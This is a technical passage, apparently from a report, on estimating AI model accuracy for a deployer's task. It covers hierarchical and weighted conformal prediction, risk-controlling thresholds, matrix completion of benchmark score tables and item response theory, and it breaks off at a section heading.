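Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, studied data in groups, such as repeated measurements on each of many patients. Ordinary conformal prediction fails for a new patient because measurements on the same patient tend to be alike. One solution is to draw a single measurement at random from each patient. The drawn measurements are exchangeable with one measurement on a new patient, but the method discards most of the data, and the prediction interval depends on the draw. When Dunn and colleagues repeated the draw 1,000 times on one simulated data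 set with 100 groups of 100 observations, the lower end of the 90% interval varied from −3.6 to −1.7, although the observations had a standard deviation of only about 1.4.

The method in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) uses every observation. It assumes that the groups are exchangeable and that the observations within each group are too. With K calibration groups, each group gets a total weight of 1/(K + 1), shared equally among its observations. The remaining 1/(K + 1) goes to the new group, whose misfit the method treats as infinite. The threshold is the point below which 1 − α of the weight lies.

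In AI evaluation, 90% confidence about an item from a new task therefore requires at least nine calibration tasks, and eight are too few even if they contain a million items in total.

Lee and colleagues compared their method with three from Dunn and colleagues in simulations with a target of 80% coverage. They used half of the groups to fit a predictor and the other half for calibration.

| Method | Coverage, 10 calibration groups of 2 | Interval width | Coverage, 50 calibration groups of 5 | Interval width |
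|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues' weighting | 85.5% | 5.4 | 81.3% | 3.8 |
| Average of the groups' distributions | 76.6% | 4.4 | 79.5% | 3.7 |
| One random observation per group | 81.8% | 4.8 | 80.5% | 3.9 |
| Intervals within groups, then across them | 89.4% | 5.7 | 96.3% | 6.3 |

Averaging the groups' distributions gives the narrowest intervals, but their coverage falls short of 80% because the average leaves no weight for the new group. Lee and colleagues proved that the shortfall can't exceed (1 − α)/(K + 1), which is about 7 percentage points with ten groups and under 2 with 50. The last method allows half the error rate at each level, which is far too cautious in practice.

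All four methods predict one observation from a new group rather than the group's average. They could give the insurer a range for the grade of a single summary from an untested task. If each item can only succeed or fail and nothing distinguishes one item from another, their predictions are almost uninformative. For example, if a model is right 80% of the time, a 90% prediction has to include both outcomes. To bound the model's accuracy on the task, the insurer has to go back to whole-task scores.

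Dunn and colleagues also predicted new observations from a group that was already in the sample. They measured how far each observation fell from a James–Stein average, which shrinks the group's own mean towards the others. The coverage guarantee holds even if the groups have nothing in common, and shrinkage can make the intervals narrower when the groups are similar. So the insurer could use other tasks to narrow its prediction intervals for single claims without relying on those tasks for coverage. It would need at least ten labels of its own for 90% coverage in Dunn and colleagues' version.

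### Local claims as the cases

If the insurer has graded summaries of its own claims, it no longer has to assume that its task resembles any other, only that the graded claims are exchangeable with future ones. The 90% guarantee is still an average over all the calibration samples the insurer might have drawn, so coverage with the sample it did draw may be higher or lower.

For independent cases without ties, the coverage that a particular calibration set achieves on all future cases follows a Beta distribution:

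coverage ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k).

This follows from the proof by ranks. If we replace each misfit with the share of all cases that have a smaller one, the n values become uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. The coverage is the k-th smallest of these numbers, so it has this distribution.

| Calibration labels | Distribution at 90% | Standard deviation | Middle 95% of the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
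| 100 | Beta(91, 10) | 3.0 points | 84% to 95% |
| 1,000 | Beta(901, 100) | 0.9 points | 88% to 92% |

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends about 1,000 calibration cases for most purposes on these grounds. An insurer with 100 can instead choose a stricter threshold by taking the 95th smallest misfit rather than the 91st. It can then be about 94% confident that the coverage is at least 90%, but its ranges will be wider.

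Checking coverage on fresh claims adds more noise, as *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) points out. With 100 calibration labels and 100 test labels, the observed coverage has a standard deviation of about 4 points, so a result of 84% would be low but not clear evidence of a problem.

### Why there is no guarantee for every claim

A claims handler would like 90% confidence about the particular file they are handling, not just on average across files. Lee and colleagues credit Vovk and colleagues, Lei and Wasserman, and Barber and colleagues with showing that guaranteeing this for individual files is impossible without further assumptions when inputs practically never repeat.

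The proof in Angelopoulos and colleagues' textbook starts with any claim x and any outcome y, however implausible. Suppose that one claim in a million were a copy of x with outcome y. A method that guarantees 90% for every input and every distribution would have to include y in its prediction for x at least 90% of the time. But 100 calibration claims would contain such a copy at most 0.01% of the time, so the calibration data would almost always look the same whether or not the copies existed. The method must therefore include y almost as often when there are no copies. Because the copies can be made as rare as we like, "almost as often" becomes at least 90% of the time.

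The same argument applies to every x and every y. For a yes-or-no label, the prediction must include "success" at least 90% of the time and "failure" at least 90% of the time, so it must include both at least 80% of the time. For an unbounded numerical outcome, the interval must be infinitely wide at least 90% of the time. These results hold even when the true distribution is simple and smooth, because the method's guarantee must also hold for distributions that aren't.

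A weaker aim is 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of all claims, however the group is defined. Overall coverage of 99% is enough, because even if all the errors fell in one such group, its error rate would be at most 10%. Reaching 99% takes at least 99 labels and widens the range for every claim. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that no other method can do much better than this crude one without assumptions about the distribution.

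### Guarantees for chosen groups

The insurer can do better if it names the groups in advance. Suppose 90% of its claims are motor claims and 10% are liability claims. A method could be right about every motor claim, wrong about every liability claim and still have 90% coverage. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* illustrates the same problem with two groups of people.

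Calibrating each group separately prevents this. The insurer sorts the misfits of the liability claims alone and uses them to set a threshold for those claims. The proof by ranks then applies within the group. However, each group needs its own labels, at least nine for 90% coverage and about 100 to bring the standard deviation of the coverage down to 3 points. Ten types of claim would need about 1,000 labels at that precision. If liability claims are rare, the insurer can grade a larger share of them than of other claims, because the guarantee needs only random selection within each group.

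The groups can also depend on the outcome. Suppose the insurer wants a warning on at least 90% of the summaries that are *wrong*. It sorts the graded summaries that were wrong by the AI judge's confidence, from lowest to highest. If there are 19, it sets the threshold at the 18th one's confidence and flags every new summary at or below that level.

This calibration takes at least nine wrong summaries. A model with 80% accuracy produces nine in about 45 labeled summaries, while one with 95% accuracy takes about 180, so better models need more labels. The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms. If the judge's confidence is unrelated to correctness, the insurer will flag about 90% of the correct summaries too.

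### When the mix of claims changes

Suppose the insurer graded 400 claims last year, when 80% of its claims were short and 20% long, and this year half are long. The old claims are no longer exchangeable with the new ones. If the model is as good as before on each kind, *weighted* conformal prediction can correct for the change. It gives each calibration case a weight proportional to how much more common that kind of input has become:

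w(x) = frequency of x now / frequency of x before.

Short claims get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and long ones 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The threshold is the misfit below which 1 − α of the total weight lies. That total includes the new claim's weight, and the new claim's misfit is treated as infinite. If the weights are right, the 1 − α guarantee holds again.

Uneven weights leave less information. A standard approximation in survey statistics for the *effective sample size* is

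n_eff = (w₁ + … + w_n)² / (w₁² + … + w_n²).

Here the 400 old labels give about as much information as 256 new ones. If 80% of this year's claims were long, that number would fall to 123. If all were long, it would be 80, the number of long claims in the old sample. If this year's claims included a kind that was absent last year, the ratio would be infinite and no weighting could help.

The guarantee also assumes that the insurer knows the ratios. With two lengths of claim it can find them by counting, but with whole documents it has to estimate how likely each text was before and how likely it is now. Lee, Jung and Hong (2026), in *Predicting Current Outcomes From Historical Survey Data With Weighted Conformal Prediction*, note that guarantees can deteriorate when the weights are estimates. They used old health surveys to predict cholesterol levels in the current US population, adjusting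 for changes in the population and for how the surveys had selected people. Their lower limit on coverage includes a term for errors in the weights, which shrinks with more data at a rate that depends on the number of continuous variables. In their simulations the coverage was close to the target, while methods that used only group membership could miss it substantially.

Weighting could in principle extend results from benchmark items to insurance claims, but this requires the model's chance of success to depend only on the features used for the weights. If those features were length and apparent difficulty, a benchmark document and a document from the insurer's files that matched on both would have to be equally easy to summarise. The insurer can't confirm this with ungraded claims, however many it has. The assumption is much more plausible when the change is in the mix of the insurer's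 own claims.

### Deciding when the model should answer

Often the insurer needs a rule for which summaries can go out unchecked and which should go to a person, rather than a range for each grade. Suppose the AI judge gives each summary a confidence score, and the insurer sends out those above a threshold. Raising the threshold can only reduce the number of wrong summaries that go out.

*Conformal risk control* chooses the threshold from graded examples. It extends split conformal prediction from misses to any loss between 0 and 1 that can only fall as the rule becomes more cautious. Here the loss is 1 if a wrong summary goes out and 0 otherwise. The insurer takes the lowest threshold for which

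(wrong summaries sent out + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 counts the next summary as an error, meaning that it is wrong and goes out. If the threshold were instead chosen using that summary's true grade, so that errors made up at most α of the n + 1 cases, the new case's expected loss would be at most α, because exchangeability makes it no more likely to be an error than any other case. The actual rule counts the new case as an error whatever its true grade, so its threshold is at least as strict.

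With 200 graded summaries and α = 5%, the rule allows nine errors. Suppose 130 of the 200 meet a threshold and are sent out, and nine of those are wrong. Then at most 5% of *all* claims, on average, will go out with a wrong summary. But 9/130, or about 7%, of the summaries sent out are wrong, and the guarantee does not cover that rate. Customers who receive an unchecked summary would probably care more about the 7%.

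Raising the threshold can increase the error rate among the summaries sent out, because a stricter rule may hold back correct summaries and still send wrong ones. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and three co-authors, 2021) can handle such cases. For each candidate threshold, it tests the hypothesis that the error rate is above the limit, and it allows only thresholds where that hypothesis is rejected.

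Suppose the insurer wants at most 10% of the summaries it sends out to be wrong, and accepts a 10% chance of approving a threshold that misses this target because of an unrepresentative calibration sample. It fixes three thresholds in advance and tests them from strictest to loosest, stopping at the first failure. This procedure keeps the overall chance of a false approval to at most 10% without a correction for multiple tests.

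| Threshold | Summaries sent out, of 200 | Wrong | Chance of so few errors if the true rate were 10% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60 | 1 | 1.4% | Allowed |
| Middle | 100 | 4 | 2.4% | Allowed |
| Loose | 130 | 9 | 15% | Not allowed |

The insurer would use the middle threshold and have people check half of its summaries. At the loose threshold the observed error rate is also below 10%, but 130 summaries are too few to rule out a true rate above 10%. Even with no errors, a threshold needs 22 summaries above it to pass the test for a 10% limit, and 45 for a 5% limit.

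Both methods require graded summaries produced by the model the insurer will use, on the mix of claims it will have. If the vendor replaces the model, the old labels are no longer exchangeable with the new model's results, so the insurer has to grade a fresh sample before relying on the threshold again.

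## Tables of published scores: predicting one benchmark from others

The conformal bounds for a scorecard don't account for correlations between scores. A model that does well on graduate-level science questions usually does well in competition mathematics too, so one score helps predict the other. Researchers have used such correlations to fill gaps in tables of published scores, and an insurer might hope to estimate a model's score on its own task the same way.

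To test these methods, researchers build a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They hide some of the known scores, predict them from the rest, and compare the predictions with the hidden scores.

### How a few numbers can describe a table

Suppose models average 70% on benchmark P and 40% on benchmark Q, and each step in a model's strength adds 10 points on P and 20 on Q. If a new model scores 75% on P, it is half a step stronger than average, so its predicted score on Q is 50%. This method uses one number for each model, its strength, and two for each benchmark, its average score and its gain per step.

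Models of equal strength can still differ, for example because one is better at coding and the other at searching the web. A second number for each model can capture this, and each benchmark then needs a second gain:

score = benchmark average + a₁b₁ + a₂b₂

The numbers a₁ and a₂ describe the model, and b₁ and b₂ describe the benchmark. With the averages removed, such a table has *rank* 2. A table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks has 11,172 cells, but a rank-2 description needs only 2 × (84 + 133) = 434 numbers besides the averages. If the description fits, a modest share of the scores is enough to estimate the rest. Computer scientists call this kind of estimation *matrix completion*.

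The average and the gains for Q come from other models' scores on Q, so neither can be calculated for a benchmark that no model has been tested on.

### The general factor

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) compared 591 language models on 12 tests. All 66 correlations between pairs of tests were positive, averaging 0.73. A single *general factor*, which raises or lowers all of a model's scores together, accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in human intelligence tests. Nine of the 12 tests came from one benchmark, MMLU, and Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that the similarity of the tests may have inflated the figure.

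A strong general factor describes how models differ on the same tests, so a model can still do much better on some tests than on others. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the average score was 18% on school mathematics problems and 74% on a test of resolving ambiguous sentences. Across the 12 tests, the averages had a standard deviation of about 18 points. By the formula for n₀, a between-task spread that large means that, for a model with average scores, the other scores are only as informative as about seven local labels. An insurer could therefore know exactly how strong a model is in general and still have little idea how often it will summarise a claim correctly.

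More recent tables also have a dominant factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor explained 75% of the variance in ten benchmarks across 156 models. But researchers disagree about how many other factors there are. The same standard statistical test suggested five factors in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) but only one in *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), which used a different leaderboard.

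The general factor may also have weakened as developers began training models specifically to reason. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that the leading component of four benchmarks explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those from September 2024 onwards. The first figure is based on eight models and the second on only four, so they are weak evidence of a trend.

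Zhu's study is closer to a deployer's problem because four of its 12 benchmarks imitate paid professional work or the use of software tools. Zhu predicted each of these from the other 11, using 96 configurations with complete scores, where a configuration is a model at a particular setting, such as a level of reasoning effort. The average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance, and a three-factor description explained 81%. If scores on a benchmark had a standard deviation of 20 points, the remaining 19% would mean a typical error of about 9 points.

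Release date and model scale alone explained 46%. Newer models tend to be better at everything, which makes benchmarks easier to predict from one another in a table that spans several generations. That trend doesn't help an insurer choose between two models released in the same month. Zhu also kept the other three professional benchmarks among the predictors, and notes that withholding all four would have been a stricter test. These results don't show whether the benchmarks predict performance in real professional work.

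### Observational scaling laws

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used the same kind of structure to forecast how larger models would perform. Researchers normally study the effect of scale by training a series of models of different sizes, which is expensive. Ruan and colleagues instead used about 100 public models. They summarised each model's standard benchmark scores in a few capability numbers, then fitted a curve from those numbers to performance on a harder task. They could use scores on simpler, non-agent benchmarks to predict how well models such as GPT-4 would perform as agents.

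The method fits a separate curve for each harder task, so it needs earlier models' results on that task. It also needs nearly complete scores on the standard benchmarks, which is a problem for newer models because their developers report results on different sets of benchmarks.

### When accuracy follows a straight line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared image classifiers' accuracy on familiar data, similar to their training images, with their accuracy on unfamiliar data, such as images from new locations. The two accuracies were strongly correlated on many pairs of data sets, including satellite and wildlife photographs. For these pairs, someone who has tested several classifiers on both data sets can fit a line that predicts a new classifier's accuracy on the unfamiliar data from its accuracy on the familiar data.

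The line can be steep or lie far below the line of equal accuracy, so accuracy on familiar data is not enough to predict how much accuracy will fall. The correlation was also weaker for some artificial image distortions and for a set of tissue images. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) describes cases where the points form a moon shape instead of a line. These cases involve spurious correlations, where features go with the right answer in some of the data but do not determine it. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that noisy data combined with irrelevant features could make the correlation negative, so that classifiers with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse on unfamiliar data.

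Agreement between models offers a partial check that needs no labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek et al., 2022) measured how often pairs of classifiers gave the same answer. When accuracies on two test sets followed a line closely, agreement followed almost the same line, and when the relation between accuracies was weak, the relation between agreements was weak too. An insurer could try this with models that accept or reject claims, since it only has to count matching decisions. Summaries are harder because two correct ones can use different words. The check can also mislead, because *Accuracy on the Curve* found that agreement lay above accuracy under spurious correlations, so a forecast based on agreement would be too optimistic.

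### A table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) ran the most thorough test on recent language models in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*. They collected scores from company announcements, technical reports and public leaderboards up to May 2026. Their raw table had 188 models and 316 benchmarks, with 7.6% of the cells filled. They merged near-duplicates, then kept only models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least eight. This left 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 2,604 scores filling 23.3% of the cells.

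When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid some of this table's scores and predicted them using different numbers of factors, two factors (rank 2) gave the lowest error. On the scale that their final method uses, two factors were also best when they removed the 17 newest models and predicted each one's scores from older models and some of its own scores. The first factor tracks general capability, and the second separates long-document and coding benchmarks from web-search and competition-mathematics benchmarks.

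They also report that two factors explain over 90% of the variance in parts of the table that have no missing scores. This is weaker evidence because these parts are small. The part with the most benchmarks has 13 but covers only six models, and six models can differ from their average in at most five independent ways.

Their method, BenchPress, has four steps:

1. Convert each percentage score s to its log-odds, ln(s/(100 − s)). This stretches the scale near 0 and 100, so that going from 90% to 99% counts for slightly more than going from 50% to 90%.
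2. Rescale each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. Fit every known score as an overall level, plus an offset for the model, plus an offset for the benchmark, plus a₁b₁ + a₂b₂.
4. Use the fitted numbers to predict the missing scores, then reverse the first two steps to get percentages.

The third step uses alternating least squares, which holds the benchmarks' numbers fixed while finding the best numbers for the models by regression, then does the reverse, and repeats. A penalty on large values, another form of shrinkage, pulls the a's and b's towards zero. It matters most for models and benchmarks with few scores.

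### How accurate the predictions were

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested prediction methods by repeatedly hiding a random part of each model's scores. BenchPress predicted the hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 points, compared with about 10 points for using each benchmark's average as the prediction. Some regression methods were about as accurate but made no prediction for many of the missing scores. Ruan and colleagues' method had a median error of 5.9 points on the eight benchmarks with the most scores, although it was designed for tables with far fewer missing scores.

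GPT-5.5, a language model, did better than BenchPress when it was given the names of the models and benchmarks, with a median error of 3.5 points. Without the names, its error was 4.7 points. The names may have let it use published results it had memorized, which would not help with an insurer's private task.

The results also held up on other tables. The median error was 4.4 points on an August 2026 update with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, and 2.9 points on each of two separate tables built from the public collections HELM and Every Eval Ever. But simply predicting each benchmark's median score gave an error of 4.1 points on HELM and 7.0 on Every Eval Ever, so a small error can partly reflect a table that is easy to predict.

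Some of the error comes from the published scores themselves, which vary too much for any method to predict exactly. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that a score can change by 1 to 3 points when someone repeats a test, and by more than 5 when different software runs it.

An error of 4.6 points can matter a lot to a deployer, though. If the method predicts that a model will score 95% and the true score is 4.6 points lower, the model fails 9.6% of the time instead of 5%. An insurer using it to summarize a thousand claims would get 96 wrong summaries instead of 50. Errors may be smaller for scores this high, since higher-scoring models were easier to predict. But across the whole test, half of the errors were larger than the median, and the median doesn't show how much larger.

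### Five chosen benchmarks and 27 new models

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also looked for a few benchmarks that would predict the rest. Five reduced the median error to 3.93 points: the academic knowledge tests GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, Humanity's Last Exam, the programming contest rating Codeforces, and the puzzle test ARC-AGI-1. Five cheaper benchmarks gave a median error of 4.55 points.

This calculation counts the scores on the five chosen benchmarks as predictions with zero error. They could make up as much as 16% of the table's scores if every model had all five. In that case, 3.93 would be only about the 40th percentile of the errors on the scores that BenchPress actually predicted. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also chose the five benchmarks using the same table on which they measured the error, and they warn against treating the result as a forecast for other tables.

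A more realistic test covered 27 models released between early and late 2025. Each model's scores were predicted using only models released earlier and a few of its own known scores. The median error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

The known scores again count as zero error, which makes a large difference here. Grok 3 Beta had 21 published scores. With ten of them known, the calculation includes ten zeros and at most 11 real errors, so the median can't be larger than the smallest real error. Comparing models that have few published scores with models that have many shows the effect.

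| New model | Published scores | Median error, 5 known | Median error, 10 known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Beta | 21 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 23 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5 | 67 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79 | 7.0 | 5.7 |

When ten of a model's scores were known, the median error was below 2 points for all seven models with 25 or fewer scores, and 4.2 to 5.7 points for the three with more than 60. The larger errors are closer to what someone predicting a full scorecard should expect. For those three models, knowing ten scores instead of five reduced the error by only about a point.

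BenchPress was better at ranking models, and ordered two models correctly 92% of the time when their true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points. It was less good at finding the best models. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos used its predictions to pick the top tenth of models on a benchmark, they typically found 72% of the true top tenth.

### What made predictions better or worse

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested 16 possible influences on prediction error. A benchmark was easier to predict if its scores varied little between models, if many models had taken it, and if the table included another benchmark that correlated with it at 0.85 or more. A model was easier to predict if it was a reasoning model, had high scores, had many known scores, or closely resembled another model in the table. Predictions were also more accurate when the table included recently released models.

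Removing every other benchmark in the same category, such as the other mathematics benchmarks when predicting a mathematics score, made no detectable difference to BenchPress's accuracy. The general factor probably explains much of this, since coding and science scores also indicate how strong a model is. So an insurer shouldn't assume that a benchmark is a good guide to its own work just because both involve summarising documents. It would have to check whether models that do well on one also do well on the other.

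High correlations in a sparse table can also be due to chance. GDPval, a test of professional work, correlated at 0.99 with WideSearch, a test of web search, but only five models had scores on both. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that such a correlation is little evidence of a real connection. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would have a correlation of at least 0.85, positive or negative, about 7% of the time, so someone who checks dozens of candidate benchmarks will usually find at least one correlation that strong by chance.

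### Recognising a bad prediction

To find out which predictions to trust, Zeng and Papailiopoulos trained small neural networks to estimate the size of each prediction's error. The inputs included how much different prediction methods disagreed and how many scores were known for the model and the benchmark. The fifth of predictions with the smallest estimated errors had a median actual error of 1.83 points, and the three fifths with the smallest had a median of 3.10. BenchPress can therefore flag many of its bad predictions. Some of the predictions with small estimated errors may be for benchmarks on which most models score about the same, where any method would do well.

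They used the same risk estimates to build conformal intervals. They measured misfit as the actual error divided by the estimated risk, so riskier predictions got wider intervals. The 90% intervals were about 27 points wide. Centered on a predicted score of 80%, an interval of that width would run from 66.5% to 93.5%, or between 65 and 335 failures in a thousand.

Even these intervals describe only published scores. Developers choose which benchmarks to report and may leave out results that make their models look bad, so the 77% of cells that are empty may differ from the ones that researchers can hide and check. An insurer's task differs even more from those tested cells, because most of the inputs to the risk estimate don't exist for a task without scores.

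### Using the answers as well as the scores

*Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) finds similar models using their saved answers, which contain information that scores leave out. The method turns every question and answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares two models' answers to similar questions, even if the models never received the same question. To predict a missing score, it averages the scores of the five most similar models that have taken the benchmark. It can also improve an estimate based on a few questions from the benchmark itself.

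They compared it with a matrix-completion method based on Zeng and Papailiopoulos's, hiding half of the scores and excluding all models from the target model's developer. The table gives the *mean* error in percentage points, which reflects the full size of large misses.

| Collection | Models | Matrix completion | Similar answers | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 10 | 13.9 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
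| HELM | 93 | 10.5 | 10.4 | 10.0 |
| Every Eval Ever | 10 | 10.9 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Every Eval Ever | 45 | 9.6 | 7.0 | 6.9 |

Saved answers helped most when there were few models to learn from. With all 93 HELM models, the combined method's advantage over matrix completion was not statistically significant. Matrix completion had mean errors of about 10 points or more throughout. BenchPress had a median error of 4.6, but the tests differ too much to compare these figures directly. Helm and colleagues hid scores at random, and they caution that which scores are missing in practice depends on the developer, the release date and how well people expect a model to do.

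### Giving the insurer's task a column

None of these methods can predict accuracy on the insurer's claims from public scores alone, because no model has a score on those claims. The insurer would first have to grade several other models on its claims, which would add a column for its task to the table.

An experiment by Zeng and Papailiopoulos suggests how useful such a column would be. For each of 23 benchmarks with at least 30 scores, they hid all but five to 20 models' scores, then predicted the scores of ten other models. The last column below shows how many of the new model's own summaries would need to be graded to get an 80% interval of the same width, if its accuracy is about 80%.

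| Other models with scores | Median error | Width of 80% interval | Equivalent local labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8 | 32 | 10 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25 | 16 |
| 15 | 4.9 | 23 | 19 |
| 20 | 4.7 | 23 | 20 |

If the insurer has already graded five earlier models on its claims, the public scores and those old grades together may therefore be about as informative as ten new labels. This assumes that the insurer's task behaves like a popular benchmark and that its old grades are as precise as published scores. With 50 graded summaries per model, each of the insurer's scores would have a standard error of almost 6 points, so the old grades would be less informative.

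A benchmark's column may mislead when it has scores from only two or three earlier models. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) describes a test in which one benchmark had only two known scores, so close together that another model's score was 15 standard deviations above their mean. When a standard regression method had that score as one of its inputs, its typical error across all the models held out in that round was about twice that of MatrixFormer, the paper's own method.

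Creating a column just to assess one new model would be a poor use of an expert's time. Grading five other models on 50 claims each takes 250 labels and saves at most about ten on the new model. The insurer would have to assess about 25 new models before it had saved 250 labels, and by then the five original models would be old.

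## Question-by-question records: item response theory and its limits with stronger models

A benchmark score shows how many questions a model got right, but not which ones. Two models that both score 60% may have failed the same questions or quite different ones. Many public leaderboards also release the result for each question. Educational testers have long analyzed such records with *item response theory* (IRT), which assigns each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty, then predicts results from the two. In principle, an ability measured on public questions could predict a model's success on an insurer's claims, as long as the claims have difficulties on the same scale.

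### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

In the *two-parameter logistic model*, a model with ability θ succeeds on an item with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here b is the item's *difficulty* and a is its *discrimination*. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. Discrimination determines how quickly the chance of success changes around that point. If a = 1, a model one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and a model one unit below it succeeds 27% of the time. If a = 3, the figures are 95% and 5%.

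The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty leaves the probabilities unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving every discrimination. Analysts therefore fix the scale by convention, for example by setting the mean of the abilities to 0 and their standard deviation to 1.

Estimating the items' parameters, or *calibrating* the items, takes a table of successes and failures for a set of source models. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, use this procedure:

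1. Choose starting values for all the abilities, difficulties and discriminations.
2. Hold the item parameters fixed and find the abilities that best fit the results.
3. Hold the abilities fixed and find the best difficulty and discrimination for each item.
4. Rescale everything to the chosen zero and unit, then repeat from step 2 until the numbers settle.

BenchPress alternates between models and benchmarks in a similar way. The procedure can converge to values that are not the best overall because the formula multiplies abilities by discriminations.

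Once the items have parameters, a new model needs only an ability. If u is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the best-fitting ability satisfies

a₁u₁ + … + a_nu_n = a₁P₁ + … + a_nP_n.

When all the discriminations are equal, the best-fitting ability is the one at which the expected number of successes equals the actual number. For four items with a = 1 and difficulties of −1, 0, 1 and 2, two successes give an ability of 0.5 and three give about 1.9. Four successes give no finite estimate, because a higher ability always fits better. To avoid this, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, add a prior for ability.

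### Item information

Some items say much more about ability than others. The *Fisher information* of an item measures this:

I = a²P(1 − P).

An item's information is largest when the model has a 50% chance of success, where it equals a²/4. The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. With a = 1, a hundred items whose difficulty equals the model's ability have a total information of 25, so the standard error is 0.2. An item three units too easy has an information of only 0.045, so between five and six of them are needed to replace one well-matched item.

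These sums assume *local independence*: once we know a model's ability, its success on one item tells us nothing more about its success on another. Real items often break this assumption. Ten claims under the same policy wording may all go wrong because the model misreads one clause. If the leftover errors on n equally informative items have an average correlation of ρ, the items are worth only

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

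independent ones. With ρ = 0.05, a hundred items are worth about 17, and no number of items is worth more than 20.

### From ability to task accuracy

To predict a model's accuracy on a task, the insurer would calculate its chance of success on each item and average them. Suppose a model has ability 1 and every item has discrimination 1. On a task whose items have difficulties of −1 and 0, the chances are 88% and 73%, so the predicted accuracy is about 81%. On a task whose items have difficulties of 1 and 2, the chances are 50% and 27%, so the predicted accuracy is about 38%.

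If the ability estimate has a standard error of 0.2, the prediction has a standard error of about 3 percentage points for the easier task and 4.5 for the harder one. A direct estimate from 100 graded claims would have standard errors of about 4 and 5 points. In theory, then, 100 well-chosen public questions could give an estimate at least as precise as one from 100 graded claims.

But this requires calibrated claims, so, as with matrix completion, the insurer would first have to grade several earlier models on a random sample of its own claims. *Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) calls this the cold-start problem and avoids it by having an AI model rate each item's demands against a rubric.

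Calibration from a few models is imprecise. In the best case, when every source model's ability is close to a claim's difficulty and the discrimination is known to be 1, the standard error of the difficulty is 2 divided by the square root of the number of models. That is 0.2 with 100 models and 0.9 with five. An error of 0.9 changes a predicted 50% chance of success to 71% or 29%, although errors on different claims partly cancel in the average. Claims that all five models get right have no finite difficulty estimate without a prior. If the models average 80% accuracy and fail independently on any given claim, this applies to at least about a third of the claims.

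Takayama and Shimizu point out that asking one model the same question many times can reduce noise in that model's results but does not add another independent test-taker. They also warn that related models can break the assumption of independence, so five versions from the same developer may count as fewer than five independent test-takers.

### When one ability is not enough

The second requirement is that a single ability explains success on both the public questions and the claims. The *multidimensional* version of IRT relaxes this by giving each model several abilities. With two, the formula becomes

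P = 1/(1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − β))),

where a₁ and a₂ describe how much the item depends on each ability, and β sets its overall difficulty. It has the same structure as the two-factor description of a scorecard, but applies to single questions.

Suppose θ₁ is skill at reading policy wording and θ₂ is skill at calculating payouts. One model has θ₁ = 2 and θ₂ = 0, and another has θ₁ = 0 and θ₂ = 2. Half the questions depend only on reading and half only on calculation, with a weight of 1 and β = 0. Each model gets 88% of the questions that use its stronger skill and 50% of the rest, for an average of 69%. With a single ability parameter, both models would get the same estimate and a predicted score of 69% on both kinds of question, which is 19 points too low for the stronger skill and 19 points too high for the weaker one.

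Extra abilities help only if the tested questions depend on them. If none of the public questions involves calculating payouts, the insurer can't estimate that ability, and the prediction for payout claims will depend on the prior.

Adding abilities has not always improved results. In early experiments, Hofmann and colleagues got worse results with several abilities, and also with one ability shared by six benchmarks, than with a separate ability for each benchmark. But separate abilities don't help an insurer that wants to apply an ability estimate to a new task. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) tried one, five and ten abilities, and one usually gave the most accurate score predictions on questions marked right or wrong.

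Correlated errors and missing abilities can be the same problem. If a model is worse at claims than its general ability suggests, it will do worse than predicted on nearly all of them. This shared error is the task effect u from small-area estimation in another form, so averaging over more claims doesn't remove it.

### A hundred questions instead of 14,000

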